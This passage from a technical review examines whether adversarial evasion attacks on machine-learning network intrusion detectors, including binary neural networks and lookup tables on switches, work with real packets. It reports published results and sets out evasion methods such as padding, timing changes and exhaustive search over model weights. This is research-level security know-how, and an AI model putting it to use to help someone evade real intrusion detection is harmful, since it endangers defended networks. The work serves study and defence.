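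## The case that such attacks are impractical against real traffic detectors

Researchers who attack traffic classifiers often report that small changes to the input ruin the classifier's accuracy. elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, argue that few of these results describe anything an outsider could do. They reviewed work published since 2022 and found that most of it still gives the attacker access or knowledge a real attacker would lack. They argue that research is a long way from practice, but don't claim that evasion is harmless. Their argument concerns ordinary detectors that run as software on a server.

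### Changing numbers and changing packets

In a feature-space attack, the attacker directly edits the numbers that a classifier takes as input. In a packet-space attack, which security researchers usually call a problem-space attack, the attacker sends different packets and has to accept whatever numbers those packets produce.

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, put the difference formally. Let z be the traffic and φ the computation that turns it into features, so that x = φ(z). A feature-space attack finds a change d for which the classifier gets x + d wrong. To use it on a network, the attacker also needs some traffic z′ with

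φ(z′) = x + d,

and there may be none.

Suppose a flow has 10 packets and 5,000 bytes, so its mean packet size is 500 bytes, and an attacker following the gradient would lower the mean to 400. Editing only the mean produces a record of an impossible flow, because 5,000 divided by 10 is not 400. In real traffic, the attacker could add four packets of 150 bytes each, which gives 5,600/14 = 400. But this also raises the packet and byte counts and probably changes the gaps between packets, and any of these changes could make the flow look more malicious. Pierazzi and colleagues call such unintended changes side-effect features.

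A packet-space attack must meet four conditions. The attacker must be able to make the change, the traffic must still do its job, it must look plausible, and the change must survive any filtering before classification. These conditions are demanding, but attackers can sometimes meet them. Pierazzi and colleagues met them for Android apps, taking a few minutes on average to disguise a malicious app from a leading classifier.

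Zou, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Analysis of Neural Network Detectors for Network Attacks* that several published attacks on traffic detectors assume the attacker can alter the data after the network has captured it. Real attackers have to make their changes before they send the packets.

Zou and colleagues tested how much this matters for ARP poisoning, in which a forged message tricks computers on a local network into sending traffic to the wrong machine. Their detector takes 42 bytes of a single packet as input, so turning an adversarial example back into a packet is easy. Of the 17 standard attack methods they ran against it, nine produced adversarial examples, 588 in total, but none of these worked as an attack when the researchers sent them to a real machine. Most of the examples in one batch they examined were no longer ARP packets, because the method had changed the field that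 identifies the protocol. Zou and colleagues call this an elementary mistake that no sensible attacker would make, and they went on to forbid changes to such fields.

Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026) report one of the sharpest drops in accuracy in *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*. They trained three classifiers on traffic from Internet-connected devices, and the best, a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote), labelled 99.98% of flows correctly. They then shifted each input feature by one hundredth of a standard deviation, in directions calculated using a neural network, and the forest's accuracy fell to 26.8%.

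The forest had 30 input features, including a flow identifier, a timestamp, and the number and size of the packets that the victim sent back. The researchers' own software assigned the identifier, so no sender could change it, and a sender can influence the victim's replies only indirectly. Some of the steps are also too small to make in real traffic. If packet counts had a standard deviation of 50, for example, a step of 0.01 standard deviations would add half a packet. Raj and colleagues describe the changes as modest adjustments that an attacker could plausibly make, but they also write that their attacks "will still result in broken network packet samples". Their result shows that the forest is fragile, but it is poor evidence of what an attacker could do to it over a network.

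In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri and colleagues (2026) treat evasion in feature space as a weakness of the model, not as proof that traffic with those features could exist. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) warns that some flow features determine others, so changing them independently gives records that no real flow could produce.

Restricting what an attacker can change can greatly alter the results. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) allowed changes to only 42 of 82 features, mainly those that a sender can influence, and rounded counts to whole numbers. Each detector had a threshold that flagged about 1% of benign flows. Even when the attacker could roughly double a typical feature, a random forest still caught 99.7% of attack flows. An exact search for the best possible change found almost no evasions within those limits. The random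 forest was among the most robust models in Zaro's study but the most fragile in the study by Raj and colleagues, though the two used different datasets and measures, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

The neural networks in Zaro's study did worse. A small convolutional network caught 90.9% of attack flows under the same limits, but only 18.7% when a typical feature could change about fivefold. Zaro considers changes that large unrealistic, which may be too generous to the defender. An attacker can easily wait five times as long between packets, although nobody can make a full-size packet five times larger.

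Zaro also checked whether the changed flows obeyed simple arithmetic rules, such as bytes per second equaling bytes divided by duration. Depending on the attack, 74 to 93% broke at least one. But when Zaro corrected the dependent features after every step, the convolutional network's detection rate under the fivefold limit rose only from 18.7% to 20.7%, which was not statistically significant. So the attacks did not succeed merely because the records were inconsistent. Zaro acknowledges that even a record that passes these checks may not match any real sequence of packets.

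### What an outsider would need

elShehaby and Matrawy set out the obstacles as an attack tree, a diagram that breaks an attacker's goal into the things needed to reach it. Several of these are needed at the same time, which is much of the argument's strength.

An outsider has no access to the features, because the detector computes them internally. Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, add that anyone who could edit them would already have broken into the detector. An outsider therefore cannot carry out a feature-space attack directly, but could still use one to plan which packets to send.

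The attacker also lacks knowledge of the model, because organisations keep their detectors private. Even a black-box attacker needs to know which features the detector uses and how it scales them. elShehaby and Matrawy think an attacker who knows all this should no longer count as black-box, but Apruzzese and colleagues think an expert could guess some of the features, because detectors all work from the same kinds of traffic data.

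Attackers also get little feedback. A detector normally sends its alerts to administrators, so the attacker doesn't find out which attempts it flagged. Some studies assume an attacker who has broken in far enough to read the detector's decisions. elShehaby and Matrawy reply that such an attacker could use trial and error and wouldn't need gradients.

Many features are hard to change, even for an attacker who knows the detector uses them. A flag is either on or off, and a packet cannot have a negative length. The attacker also cannot make a flow last longer while shortening the gaps between packets in both directions. In *A Novel Perturb-ability Score*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2024) scored features by how easily a sender can change them. The sizes and delays of the sender's own packets score high, while the destination address scores zero. A defender could then leave out the high-scoring features,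 and an attacker who guessed that the detector used the usual features would gain little.

Finally, the altered traffic still has to work. If the attacker puts a false length in a header, the receiver discards the packet. If the attack is a database command hidden in a web request, changing the payload will probably break the command. elShehaby and Matrawy note that published attacks rarely check whether the altered traffic still does any harm.

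They found three routes that come close to being practical, each with a catch:

- Padding packets with random bytes requires no knowledge of the detector, but it can make the traffic easier to detect.
- Inferring verdicts from response times or dropped packets is slow and unreliable.
- Training a surrogate avoids queries, but the study they examined gave the attacker half of the target's training data.

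*Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi, 2026) describes a later attack that avoids some of these problems. It changes only the timing of the attacker's own packets and uses no queries or surrogate model, but it worked only on flows with enough packets.

### Detectors that keep changing

Operators may retrain a detector regularly because traffic changes over time. An attack calculated from the old model's gradients may then fail on the new one. elShehaby and Matrawy tested this on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a public dataset of labelled traffic divided by day.

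They trained a fully connected neural network with 50 inputs, a convolutional network and a linear support vector machine. Each day, they retrained all three on a random sample of the traffic so far. They gave the attacker full knowledge of one day's model and direct access to the features. They then used that model's gradients to attack it and the models of the next two days.

The table gives the results for projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats small gradient steps while keeping the total change within a limit.

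| Detector | Measure | Before attack | Day n | Day n+1 | Day n+2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network | Accuracy | 99.7% | 75.0% | 94.6% | 92.9% |
| Fully connected network | Malicious flows caught | 100% | 50.1% | 89.6% | 86.1% |
| Convolutional network | Accuracy | 99.7% | 58.4% | 93.0% | 97.1% |
| Convolutional network | Malicious flows caught | 100% | 92.0% | 96.9% | 98.2% |
| Support vector machine | Accuracy | 99.8% | 15.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
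| Support vector machine | Malicious flows caught | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

One round of retraining undid most of the damage, even though the new training data contained no adversarial examples. Two other gradient attacks gave similar results. This makes such attacks difficult for anyone who needs days to prepare them.

However, the old attack still did harm on day n+2. The fully connected network missed about 14% of malicious flows, up from almost none before the attack, and performed slightly worse than on day n+1. elShehaby and Matrawy suggest that attacking a constantly changing model becomes comparable to adding random noise, but they report no test with random noise.

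The convolutional network's fall to 58.4% accuracy is also less alarming because relatively little of it came from evasion. The network still caught 92% of the malicious flows. The researchers altered the whole test set, including the benign flows, and the figures imply that the network flagged about three quarters of the benign flows as malicious.

The support vector machine's perfect recovery is harder to explain. A linear model adds up weighted features, so an old attack should keep some of its effect unless retraining changes many weights considerably. elShehaby and Matrawy show that the models' decision boundaries moved but don't report how much the weights changed.

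elShehaby and Matrawy deliberately combined a very powerful attacker with the simplest kind of retraining. If retraining helps even here, they argue, it should also help against weaker attackers. That doesn't quite follow, because changing the model's gradients doesn't hinder an attacker who never used them. They themselves expect retraining to have little effect on random padding.

### The same obstacles at a switch

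elShehaby and Matrawy don't discuss switches, so applying their obstacles to one is a matter of inference from how the switch systems work.

A switch model's input can be much simpler. Qin and colleagues' header model takes 120 bits straight from one packet, so the attacker has almost no feature computation to reverse. But the attacker can't freely change most of those bits. The destination address, destination port and protocol take up 56 bits, and the choice of target largely fixes them. The source address takes another 32, and an attacker who needs replies can't forge it, though one with a botnet can choose among many real addresses. The source port and packet length take 16 bits each. Packets on ordinary links are at most about 1,500 bytes long, so only 11 of the length bits can vary. A lone attacker therefore controls about 27 of the 120 bits, and whether that is enough to change the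 model's output depends on its weights. The 2024 scoring scheme would allow even fewer, because it treats all port numbers as unchangeable, but a sender can usually pick the source port freely.

Models that use flow features are harder to fool by altering packets. The server's replies determine half of the totals in Qin and colleagues' flow model, and changing one of N3IC's features also changes others. But N3IC gives its model the feature values in plain binary, so the attacker doesn't have to guess how the detector scales them.

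Keeping the traffic functional is easier in both cases. These models don't take the payload as input, so an attacker can leave a malicious web request as it is and change only the headers, sizes or timing. An attacker sending a flood has even more freedom, because the flood's content hardly matters.

The feedback an attacker gets depends on what the switch does after classifying traffic. Apruzzese and colleagues note that a detector that blocks traffic automatically lets attackers learn its verdicts by checking which of their messages arrive. Similarly, if a switch drops packets it classifies as malicious, the sender can try a connection and see whether the server answers. No answer could also mean that the packet was lost or the server ignored it, but repeating the attempt helps. In Qin and colleagues' design, each new test needs a new flow. The attacker can create one by changing only the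 source port, although that also changes the model's input.

A dropped packet reveals much less than many black-box experiments assume. The query attack that Zaro used had access to the detector's numerical score after every change, which showed whether the change had brought it closer to evading detection. A switch that drops packets reveals only whether each one got through. N3IC only flags flows, so the sender may learn nothing. Apruzzese and colleagues also point out that repeated attempts may trigger other alarms.

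The hardware doesn't prevent retraining. Qin and colleagues' controller can write new weights into the switch without replacing the program. How often operators would retrain is unclear, since few if any run such models today, and someone would still have to collect and label new traffic.

Retraining might also have a different effect on a BNN. The switch stores only the sign of each weight, so moving a weight from 0.30 to 0.25 changes neither the model in the data plane nor its response to an old attack. But moving a weight from 0.01 to −0.01 flips the stored value. Retraining could therefore disrupt an attacker less than in elShehaby and Matrawy's experiment, or more if many weights are close to zero. Repeating their experiment with a BNN and counting the flipped weights would show which.

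## The case that binary weights and lookup tables resist attack

Most of the obstacles that elShehaby and Matrawy describe would protect a traffic detector on any hardware. Some researchers think that very coarse arithmetic adds further protection, because it rounds away small changes to the input and gives an attacker no useful gradient.

A binary neuron's output shows only whether enough of its inputs match its weights. Suppose it has 120 inputs, 70 of which match. It outputs 1, because 70 is above the threshold of 60. If an attacker flips three of the matching bits, the count falls to 67 and the output is still 1, so the next layer receives the same input as before. In an ordinary network, the smaller sum would carry through to the next layer, where many small shifts could add up.

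The gradient fails because the sign function is flat everywhere except at zero, where it jumps. *Hyperbolic Binary Neural Network* (2025) describes the function's gradient as either infinite or zero, which gives a gradient-based attack no direction to follow. Training has the same problem, and the usual workaround is the straight-through estimator, which sets the slope to 1 for values between −1 and 1 and to 0 elsewhere. An attacker who has the weights can use the same estimator, but the direction it gives is only approximate.

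### Early evidence and an early warning

In *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks* (2017), Galloway, Taylor and Moussa made the first experimental case that binary networks resist attack. They trained image classifiers on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and binarized the hidden layers except the first. They then attacked the networks with Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient method, changing each pixel by up to 30% of its range. In a second test with the same limit, they made the adversarial examples on a small ordinary surrogate network instead. The table gives the accuracy their widest networks kept.

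| Network | Attack with the network's own gradient | Attack with a surrogate's gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 32-bit | 17% | 73% |
| Binary | 78% | 39% |
| Binary with scaling | 16% | 54% |

The 78% accuracy under the full-access attack overstates the network's robustness. The surrogate attack used less information but reduced the same network's accuracy to 39%. Adversarial examples within the limit therefore existed for about 60% of the images, but the full-access attack found them for only about 20%. Researchers call this gradient masking. The model looks robust because its gradients don't help the attacker find the adversarial examples that exist.

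Galloway and colleagues noted this themselves and found a cause. One of their binary networks produced output scores about four times larger than the ordinary network's. The function that turns scores into probabilities is almost flat for such large scores, so the gradient nearly vanishes. When they added a small learned multiplier to the hidden layers (the scaling in the table), the scores shrank and accuracy under attack fell to 16%. They suspected that the jumps in the sign function also mask gradients, which scaling can't fix.

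They still thought binary networks had an advantage against slower attacks. The Carlini-Wagner attack searches step by step for the smallest change that works. After 1,000 steps, the ordinary networks had no accuracy left, while a binary network kept 19%. A version that picked some of its weights at random on every run kept 38%. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ARBiBench*, note that later work showed that the robustness from random weights was not real.

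Shrestha and colleagues (2024) provide more recent support for the case in *On Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks Against Direct Attacks*. They trained image classifiers with 1 to 16 bits per weight and activation, leaving the first and last layers at full precision. On MNIST, the 1-bit network kept 84.5% accuracy under the fast gradient attack, compared with 33.7% for the full-precision network. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the advantage almost disappeared, at 13.7% compared with 11.9%.

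They also used the Boundary Attack, which needs no gradient. It starts from a random image that the model already misclassifies and moves it towards the original while keeping it misclassified. Accuracy therefore fell to zero for both MNIST networks, so the size of the remaining difference from the original is more informative. The full-precision network's adversarial images looked much cleaner after 200 steps than the 1-bit network's did after 1,000. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that 1-bit networks really are insensitive to small changes, although they attribute the good results against the fast gradient attack to masking.

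The evidence for this is uneven. In the main measurements, which stopped after 15 steps, only the 1-bit MNIST network took larger input changes to fool than the full-precision one. The networks with 2 to 16 bits took smaller changes.

### Turning a network into a lookup table

A switch can also run a neural network without computing any neurons. Paolini, De Marinis and colleagues (2024), in *In-Line Any-Depth Deep Neural Networks Using P4 Switches*, replaced the network with a table of its answers, a method they call distillation. It works as follows:

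1. They train a network whose input features are small whole numbers, for example with 8 bits each.
2. They run the trained network on every possible combination of inputs.
3. They write each answer into a table, at the address formed by joining the input bits.
4. The switch reads the features from a packet, joins them in the same way and looks up the answer.

With two features of 2 bits each, the table has 16 entries. If the features are 10 and 01, the switch looks up entry 1001, which might contain an instruction to drop the packet. The neural network can be any depth because the switch stores only the network's outputs.

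The table doubles in size with every extra input bit. Four 8-bit features need 2³² entries, or 4 gigabytes at one byte each, which is far more memory than a switch has. Paolini and colleagues therefore use a cascade of small networks with two inputs each. One network takes features 1 and 2, another takes features 3 and 4, and a third takes the outputs of those two. Each network becomes a 64-kilobyte table with 2¹⁶ entries, for a total of 192 kilobytes.

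The tables were compiled for a Tofino switch with 12 stages. A single table for two 8-bit features took one stage and 54 nanoseconds. On a public dataset that includes denial-of-service attacks, it reached an F1 score of about 80. A cascade of seven tables with eight features reached about 93 but needed more stages and time.

Paolini and colleagues stress that, for every input, such a table gives the same answer as the quantized network it came from. Every adversarial example against that network is therefore also one against the table, even though the table has no gradient and so might seem safer than a BNN.

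An attacker who has a copy of the table doesn't need a gradient either. A table for two 8-bit features has 65,536 entries, and a program can quickly search them all for the nearest one marked benign. The six-feature cascade from Paolini and colleagues has 2⁴⁸ possible inputs, but a sender can't freely choose them all. Its parser reads the protocol, the time-to-live value, and the TCP window size and byte count in each direction. If the sender can vary the time-to-live value and its own window size and byte count, there are at most 2²⁴ combinations to try, or about 17 million. Paolini and colleagues did not test their tables against an attacker, though other researchers tested in-switch tables in 2025.

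### How many bits an attacker must flip

For a BNN, the attacker's task comes down to counting. The eight-input neuron in the earlier example matched its weights in five positions and fired at four or more, so two flips silenced it. In general, silencing a neuron with N inputs and a popcount of p means bringing the count down to N/2 − 1, which takes

p − N/2 + 1

flips. To make a silent neuron fire takes N/2 − p flips.

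Suppose a neuron in Qin and colleagues' header model matches 66 of its 120 inputs. Turning it off takes 66 − 60 + 1 = 7 flips of matching bits. A lone attacker controls about 27 of the input bits, namely the source port and most of the packet length. If about half of those match, as they would with random weights, the attacker has 13 or 14 matching bits available and needs to flip only seven.

Changing the output of a whole network is harder than changing that of a single neuron. Every neuron in the first layer reads the same input bits, so each flip raises the count by one in some neurons and lowers it by one in others. A flip that helps to silence one neuron may push another further above its threshold. The attacker has to search for a set of flips that gives the right combination of outputs. But with 27 free bits there are at most 2²⁷ sets of flips, or about 134 million, and an attacker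 who has the weights could test them all in minutes on an ordinary computer.

The number of flipped bits is also a poor measure of how much a sender must change its traffic to carry out an attack. Suppose the eight inputs hold a packet's length in bytes. Going from 127 to 128 flips all eight bits, as in the earlier packet-count example. A neuron that matches five of the bits at 127 therefore matches only three at 128, so one byte of padding turns it off. Going from 63 to 255 takes 192 bytes of padding but flips only two bits, a quarter as many as the one-byte change.

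Coarse arithmetic can turn a small change in a number into a large change in a neuron's input. A first-layer weight can only be +1 or −1, so a neuron gives the bit worth one byte as much influence as the bit worth 1,024 bytes. Going from 1,023 to 1,024 bytes flips eleven bits at once. If nine of those bits matched the weights of the neuron in the header model before the change, its count loses nine matches and gains two, falling from 66 to 59, and the neuron stops firing. The image networks of Galloway and colleagues and of Shrestha and colleagues had a full-precision first layer, where a small change to a pixel stayed small. Their results are therefore weak evidence about a switch model that takes lengths and counts in plain binary.

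### Searching without a gradient

Khalil, Gupta and Dilkina (2018), in *Combinatorial Attacks on Binarized Neural Networks*, treated an attack on a BNN as a search problem. To show why gradient attacks can fail, they varied a single input to a small BNN and compared its true outputs with those of the smooth approximation that such attacks use. The two sets of outputs changed so differently that the gradient could point the wrong way.

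They then described the attack as an integer program, an optimisation problem in which some quantities must be whole numbers. The program has one yes-or-no variable for each neuron's output and linear rules that tie each layer to the one before. A solver searches for the change that raises the wrong class's score furthest above the original class's score without altering any input by more than a set limit. Given enough time, it finds the best possible change. The same kind of solver can also prove that no change within the limit works, which researchers call formal verification.

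The time grows quickly with the size of the network. For a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons and a very small limit, the solver took 27 seconds per image on average. With 200 neurons in each layer, it took 777 seconds. Khalil and colleagues therefore built a faster method, IProp, which works backwards through the network:

1. It works out which outputs of the last hidden layer would most favour the wrong class.
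2. It picks a few neurons in that layer that don't yet have the desired output.
3. It solves a small integer program to find outputs of the previous layer that would produce the desired ones, and repeats this down to the first layer.
4. It looks for a change to the input that produces the desired first-layer outputs, and keeps the change if the wrong class gains.

IProp found more adversarial examples than a repeated fast gradient attack for nearly all the networks and perturbation limits that Khalil and colleagues tried. On the small networks where the solver could find the best attack, IProp came close to it. They concluded that gradient attacks on BNNs are often "severely suboptimal". A good score against a gradient attack is therefore weak evidence that a BNN is robust.

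The exact search only worked on small networks, which makes the result less informative about image recognition but more relevant to switches. Siracusano and Bifulco's example has layers of 64 and 32 neurons, fewer than the network that took 27 seconds to attack. A network small enough to fit into a switch's stages is also small enough for an exact search, as long as the attacker has the weights.

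Attackers can also improve the gradient itself. In *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, Gupta and Ajanthan (2020) asked whether binary networks are robust or whether common attacks fail on them. They designed gradient attacks that work better on these networks. Zhao and colleagues summarise the paper's finding as a fake sense of robustness caused by vanishing gradients.

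### Larger comparisons

Two later studies tested binary networks against a wider range of attacks. Both used image classifiers far too large to fit in a switch.

*BreakingBED* (Vemparala, Frickenstein and colleagues, 2021) compared binary networks with ordinary ones and with networks shrunk in other ways. Under projected gradient descent, an ordinary 20-layer network fell to random guessing within five steps. The binary versions lasted between 20 and about 60 steps, and one 56-layer binary network never fell that far. Binary networks also did better against two attacks that use no gradient. But the Carlini-Wagner attack easily broke every network.

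Vemparala and colleagues say that the straight-through estimator makes attacks with full access harder. That explanation is consistent with gradient masking, and so is the failure against Carlini-Wagner. The failure doesn't prove masking, because Carlini-Wagner has no fixed limit on how much it changes the image and may have made larger changes. Masking also can't explain the results against attacks that don't use gradients. For those results, Vemparala and colleagues suggest that binary networks base their decisions on smaller regions of the image, which a search is less likely to hit.

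Zhao and colleagues tested seven kinds of binary network with ten attacks. The table shows some of their results on CIFAR-10 for an ordinary network and for the original type of BNN. Each figure is the share of initially correct answers that stayed correct under attack. Every attack had the same limit on how far it could change a pixel.

| Attack | What the attacker uses | Ordinary network | BNN |
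|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | Weights and gradients | 7.9% | 2.8% |
| NAttack | Output scores | 7.1% | 1.3% |
| Square | Output scores | 18.2% | 17.5% |
| Boundary | Labels only | 63.7% | 74.5% |
| Evolutionary | Labels only | 37.8% | 81.7% |

The BNN classified almost no images correctly under NAttack, so adversarial examples must have existed for nearly every image. The Evolutionary attack, with the same limit, failed to find most of them in 10,000 queries. Judged by that attack alone, the BNN looks more than twice as robust as the ordinary network.

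That failure could still help a defender in practice. An outsider without the weights or a surrogate model would see only which packets are dropped, which reveals labels but not scores and makes the search harder. But packet headers are a much smaller space to search than images, so this difficulty may not carry over.

On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, the order reversed for attacks with full access. The binary networks averaged 27 to 51%, against 14% for the ordinary network. But Zhao and colleagues had to cut the limit to a tenth of its usual size to see any difference, because the binary networks had no accuracy left at the usual limit. In further experiments, binary networks did relatively better when they had fewer training images per class or when both networks were much narrower.

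The narrower networks are somewhat relevant here because switch models are tiny, but an equally tiny ordinary network is a weak baseline for robustness. Zhao and colleagues also conclude that binary networks are consistently more robust when the attacker lacks the weights, but their own results do not fully support this. On ImageNet, the ordinary network kept 79% under the Boundary attack, while the binary ones kept only 67 to 72%.

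### Checking for gradient masking

Gradient masking has also misled researchers studying other kinds of networks. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) notes that many proposed defences depended on it and failed against stronger attacks. Researchers now use several checks for it, and some work better than others on a BNN.

One check is to compare attackers who have different amounts of information. An attacker who has the weights should never do worse than one who doesn't, so Galloway and colleagues' results of 78% and 39% were a clear warning sign.

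Another check is to remove the limit on how much the attack can change an image. If an attack can turn any image into any other, accuracy should fall to zero. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) applied this check to networks that read marks on ballots. One network still got 16% of images right when the attack could change every pixel completely, so the attack was failing because it lacked a usable gradient.

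The tester can also replace the part of the network that blocks the gradient. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness and Generalization with Dictionary Structure* (2025) did this for a function that sets small values to zero. The network ran as normal, but the gradient calculation treated the function as passing every value through unchanged. The network stayed robust, which is evidence that its robustness did not come only from masking. For a BNN, the straight-through estimator is already a replacement of this kind, and Khalil and colleagues showed how inaccurate it can be.

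The same work also compared the calculated gradients with numerical estimates, which come from changing an input slightly and measuring how the output changes. This check is misleading for a BNN. A slight change usually moves no count across its threshold, so the estimate and the true gradient are both zero. They match, but neither helps locate adversarial examples.

Using several unrelated attacks is a more general safeguard. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) cites a 2019 checklist in which Carlini and others advise researchers to vary their attacks, adapt them to the defence and run each one until it stops improving. AutoAttack, now a common benchmark, combines four attacks with fixed settings. Three follow gradients, and the fourth, Square, searches at random. For a network as small as those in switches, an exact search is better than any of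 these because it does not depend on chance or gradients.

Most of the evidence for binary weights fails these checks. The high scores against the fast gradient attack, reported by both Galloway and colleagues and Shrestha and colleagues, don't count. The good results against label-only attacks show that searching for an adversarial example is difficult, which helps only while the attacker has no better information than labels. Shrestha and colleagues' finding that a 1-bit network needs larger changes is stronger evidence because the attack didn't use gradients, but it comes from only one such attack, tested on images.

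### Coarser inputs

The best recent evidence that rounding helps comes from networks made entirely of lookups. *Binarization as an Attack Surface in Weightless Neural Networks* (Coutinho, Vargas and colleagues, 2026) studies WiSARD, a design with no weights. WiSARD divides the input bits into groups and uses each group as an address in a small memory. During training, it marks the addresses that occur for each class. To classify an input, it picks the class for which the most of that input's addresses are marked. These memories resemble Paolini and colleagues' tables, although Coutinho and colleagues did not run them on a switch.

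Their input bits come from a thermometer code, which compares a value with a row of thresholds. With thresholds at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the value 0.7 becomes 1110, as does every other value from 0.6 up to just below 0.8. A small change to the value either leaves the code unchanged or crosses a threshold, and it can't flip all the bits at once unless the thresholds are close together. However, a thermometer code needs 255 bits to distinguish 256 values, where plain binary needs eight.

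This structure gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on any particular attack. Suppose the winning class is ahead by nine addresses, and the allowed changes can affect at most four groups. Each affected group can lower the winner's count by one and raise a rival's by one, so the lead can shrink by at most eight, and the label can't change. In general, the label can't change if the lead is more than twice the number of groups that can be affected.

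Outside the guaranteed region, the protection is much weaker. When Coutinho and colleagues added random noise to MNIST images, WiSARD kept about 99% of its accuracy. They then ran a search that moved one pixel at a time just past a threshold and used the output scores to decide which moves to keep. With the same limit on total change and four thresholds per pixel, the search succeeded on 90% of images, so the noise test gave almost no indication of how well WiSARD would resist an attacker.

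Using fewer thresholds per pixel made the attack less successful. The search succeeded on 95% of images with six thresholds, 75.5% with two and 62% with one, while ordinary accuracy stayed between 94.5 and 95%. Gradient masking can't explain the difference, because the search never used a gradient. But a better search might narrow the gap, and even with one threshold the attack succeeded on most images.

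The position of the thresholds mattered even more. A related design, BTHOWeN, places them where most of the training values lie, which makes it slightly more accurate on clean images. Random noise alone cut its accuracy from 95% to 10%, because a small shift could cross several thresholds at once. With evenly spaced thresholds and no other change, its accuracy under noise was 94%.

Coutinho and colleagues also tested WiSARD detectors on three sets of network traffic. On one, CICIDS, the detectors labelled 85 to 88% of the altered attack traffic as normal. These figures probably overstate the danger, because the changes could shift every feature by 30% or more of its range, even if real packets could not produce the result. The rates also include attacks that the detectors would have missed without any changes.

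Using fewer thresholds protected the digit classifier, but the traffic results don't show whether it would protect a switch model. It might also reduce a switch model's accuracy more than it reduced the digit classifier's. In Paolini and colleagues' eight-feature cascade, cutting each feature from eight bits to four lowered the F1 score from about 93 to 89.

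## Whether an outside sender can turn an adversarial example into real packets

Coutinho and colleagues fooled their traffic detectors by editing the features directly, which an outside sender can't do. Several research groups have built attacks that change the packets instead, and some report success rates above 90%. Only one of the attacks described below was aimed at targets designed for switches, and none of those targets was a BNN.

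### What a sender can change

| Part of the traffic | What a remote sender can do |
|---|---|
| Packet sizes | Pad packets to make them larger, up to about 1,500 bytes on ordinary links |
| Gaps between packets | Wait longer before sending |
| Number of packets | Add packets that the victim discards |
| Header fields | Choose the source port, the time-to-live and a few others, as long as the packet still arrives |
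| Source address | Forge it if the attack needs no replies, or choose among the machines of a botnet |
| Destination | Nothing, because the choice of victim fixes it |
| The victim's replies | Influence them indirectly, by sending different requests |
| Other people's traffic | Nothing, apart from adding forged packets to it |

*CertTA* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sorts the usual changes into two forms: padding or delaying the attacker's existing packets, and adding dummy packets.

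Padding is hard because TCP, the protocol that carries most web traffic, delivers everything in the payload to the receiving program, so random bytes added to a web request become part of the request. Padding still works if a cooperating computer at the other end removes it, or if the attack tolerates junk data, as a flood does. Dummy packets avoid the problem because the victim's machine discards them before any program reads them.

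Padding a packet only increases its size, and delaying it only increases the gap before it. A sender can still lower the average size and gap by adding small dummy packets, as in the earlier example with bad checksums.

### From features back to packets

An attacker who knows which features would fool the model still has to find packets that produce them. Jin and Apostolaki (2024), in *Robustifying ML-powered Network Classifiers with PANTS*, hand this step to a solver, a program that finds values meeting a set of conditions or shows that none exist. Their tool, PANTS, works as follows:

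1. It runs a standard attack to get a set of features that the model gets wrong.
2. It ranks the features by how far the attack moved them, on the assumption that the ones that moved most matter most.
3. It asks the solver for packets that match the top feature and obey the attacker's limits. Then it adds the next feature, and drops any feature that makes the problem unsolvable.
4. It computes the features of the resulting packets and checks whether the model really mislabels them.

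Suppose a flow has three packets of 200, 600 and 400 bytes, and the middle one is the victim's reply. The standard attack asks for a mean size of 700 bytes. If the sender pads its own two packets by a and b bytes, the solver needs

(200 + a + 600 + 400 + b) / 3 = 700,

where a and b can't be negative and no packet may exceed 1,500 bytes. So a + b must be 900, and padding of 400 and 500 bytes will do. If the attack had asked for a mean of 300 bytes, a + b would have to be −300. No packets can satisfy that, so PANTS would drop the feature and try to fool the model with the others.

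In the tests, an attacker at one end of the connection could delay a flow by up to 20% of its duration, add up to 20 packets and pad up to 20% of the packets. A weaker attacker on the path could only delay packets. The targets were classifiers that recognise VPN traffic, identify mobile apps or estimate the quality of a video call, each built with four types of model. The median success rate over all cases was 35.3%, compared with 19.6% for Amoeba and 10.3% for BAP, two earlier attacks. Success rates varied widely, and in one example the attacker at the end of the connection succeeded against 81% of flows with a simple neural network, 94% with a convolutional network and 99.8% with a transformer.

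PANTS needs full access to the model, so these figures show that such packets exist but not that an outsider could find them. None of the three tasks involves detecting attacks, and none of the models was designed for a switch.

Jin and Apostolaki built PANTS mainly to help defenders. They added the packets it generated to the training data, including those that had failed to fool the model, since these lie close to the boundary between labels. Retraining on them improved robustness by 52.7%, and it also helped against attackers with abilities that the training had not covered. They say it did not reduce accuracy, which is nearly right. The lowest accuracy among the VPN classifiers fell from 89.0% to 86.0%, and among the app classifiers from 76.7% to 74.0%, while the accuracy of the best models barely changed. Training on adversarial features that no packets could produce lowered accuracy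 without adding much robustness.

### An attack that sees only what gets through

elShehaby and Matrawy's main objection is that an outsider has neither the model nor its features. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems*, designed an attack for exactly that position. Their attacker controls a botnet on the public Internet. The detector sits on the link into the victim's network, ignores payloads, and drops or slows any traffic that it considers malicious. The attacker knows nothing about the detector and observes only whether traffic gets through.

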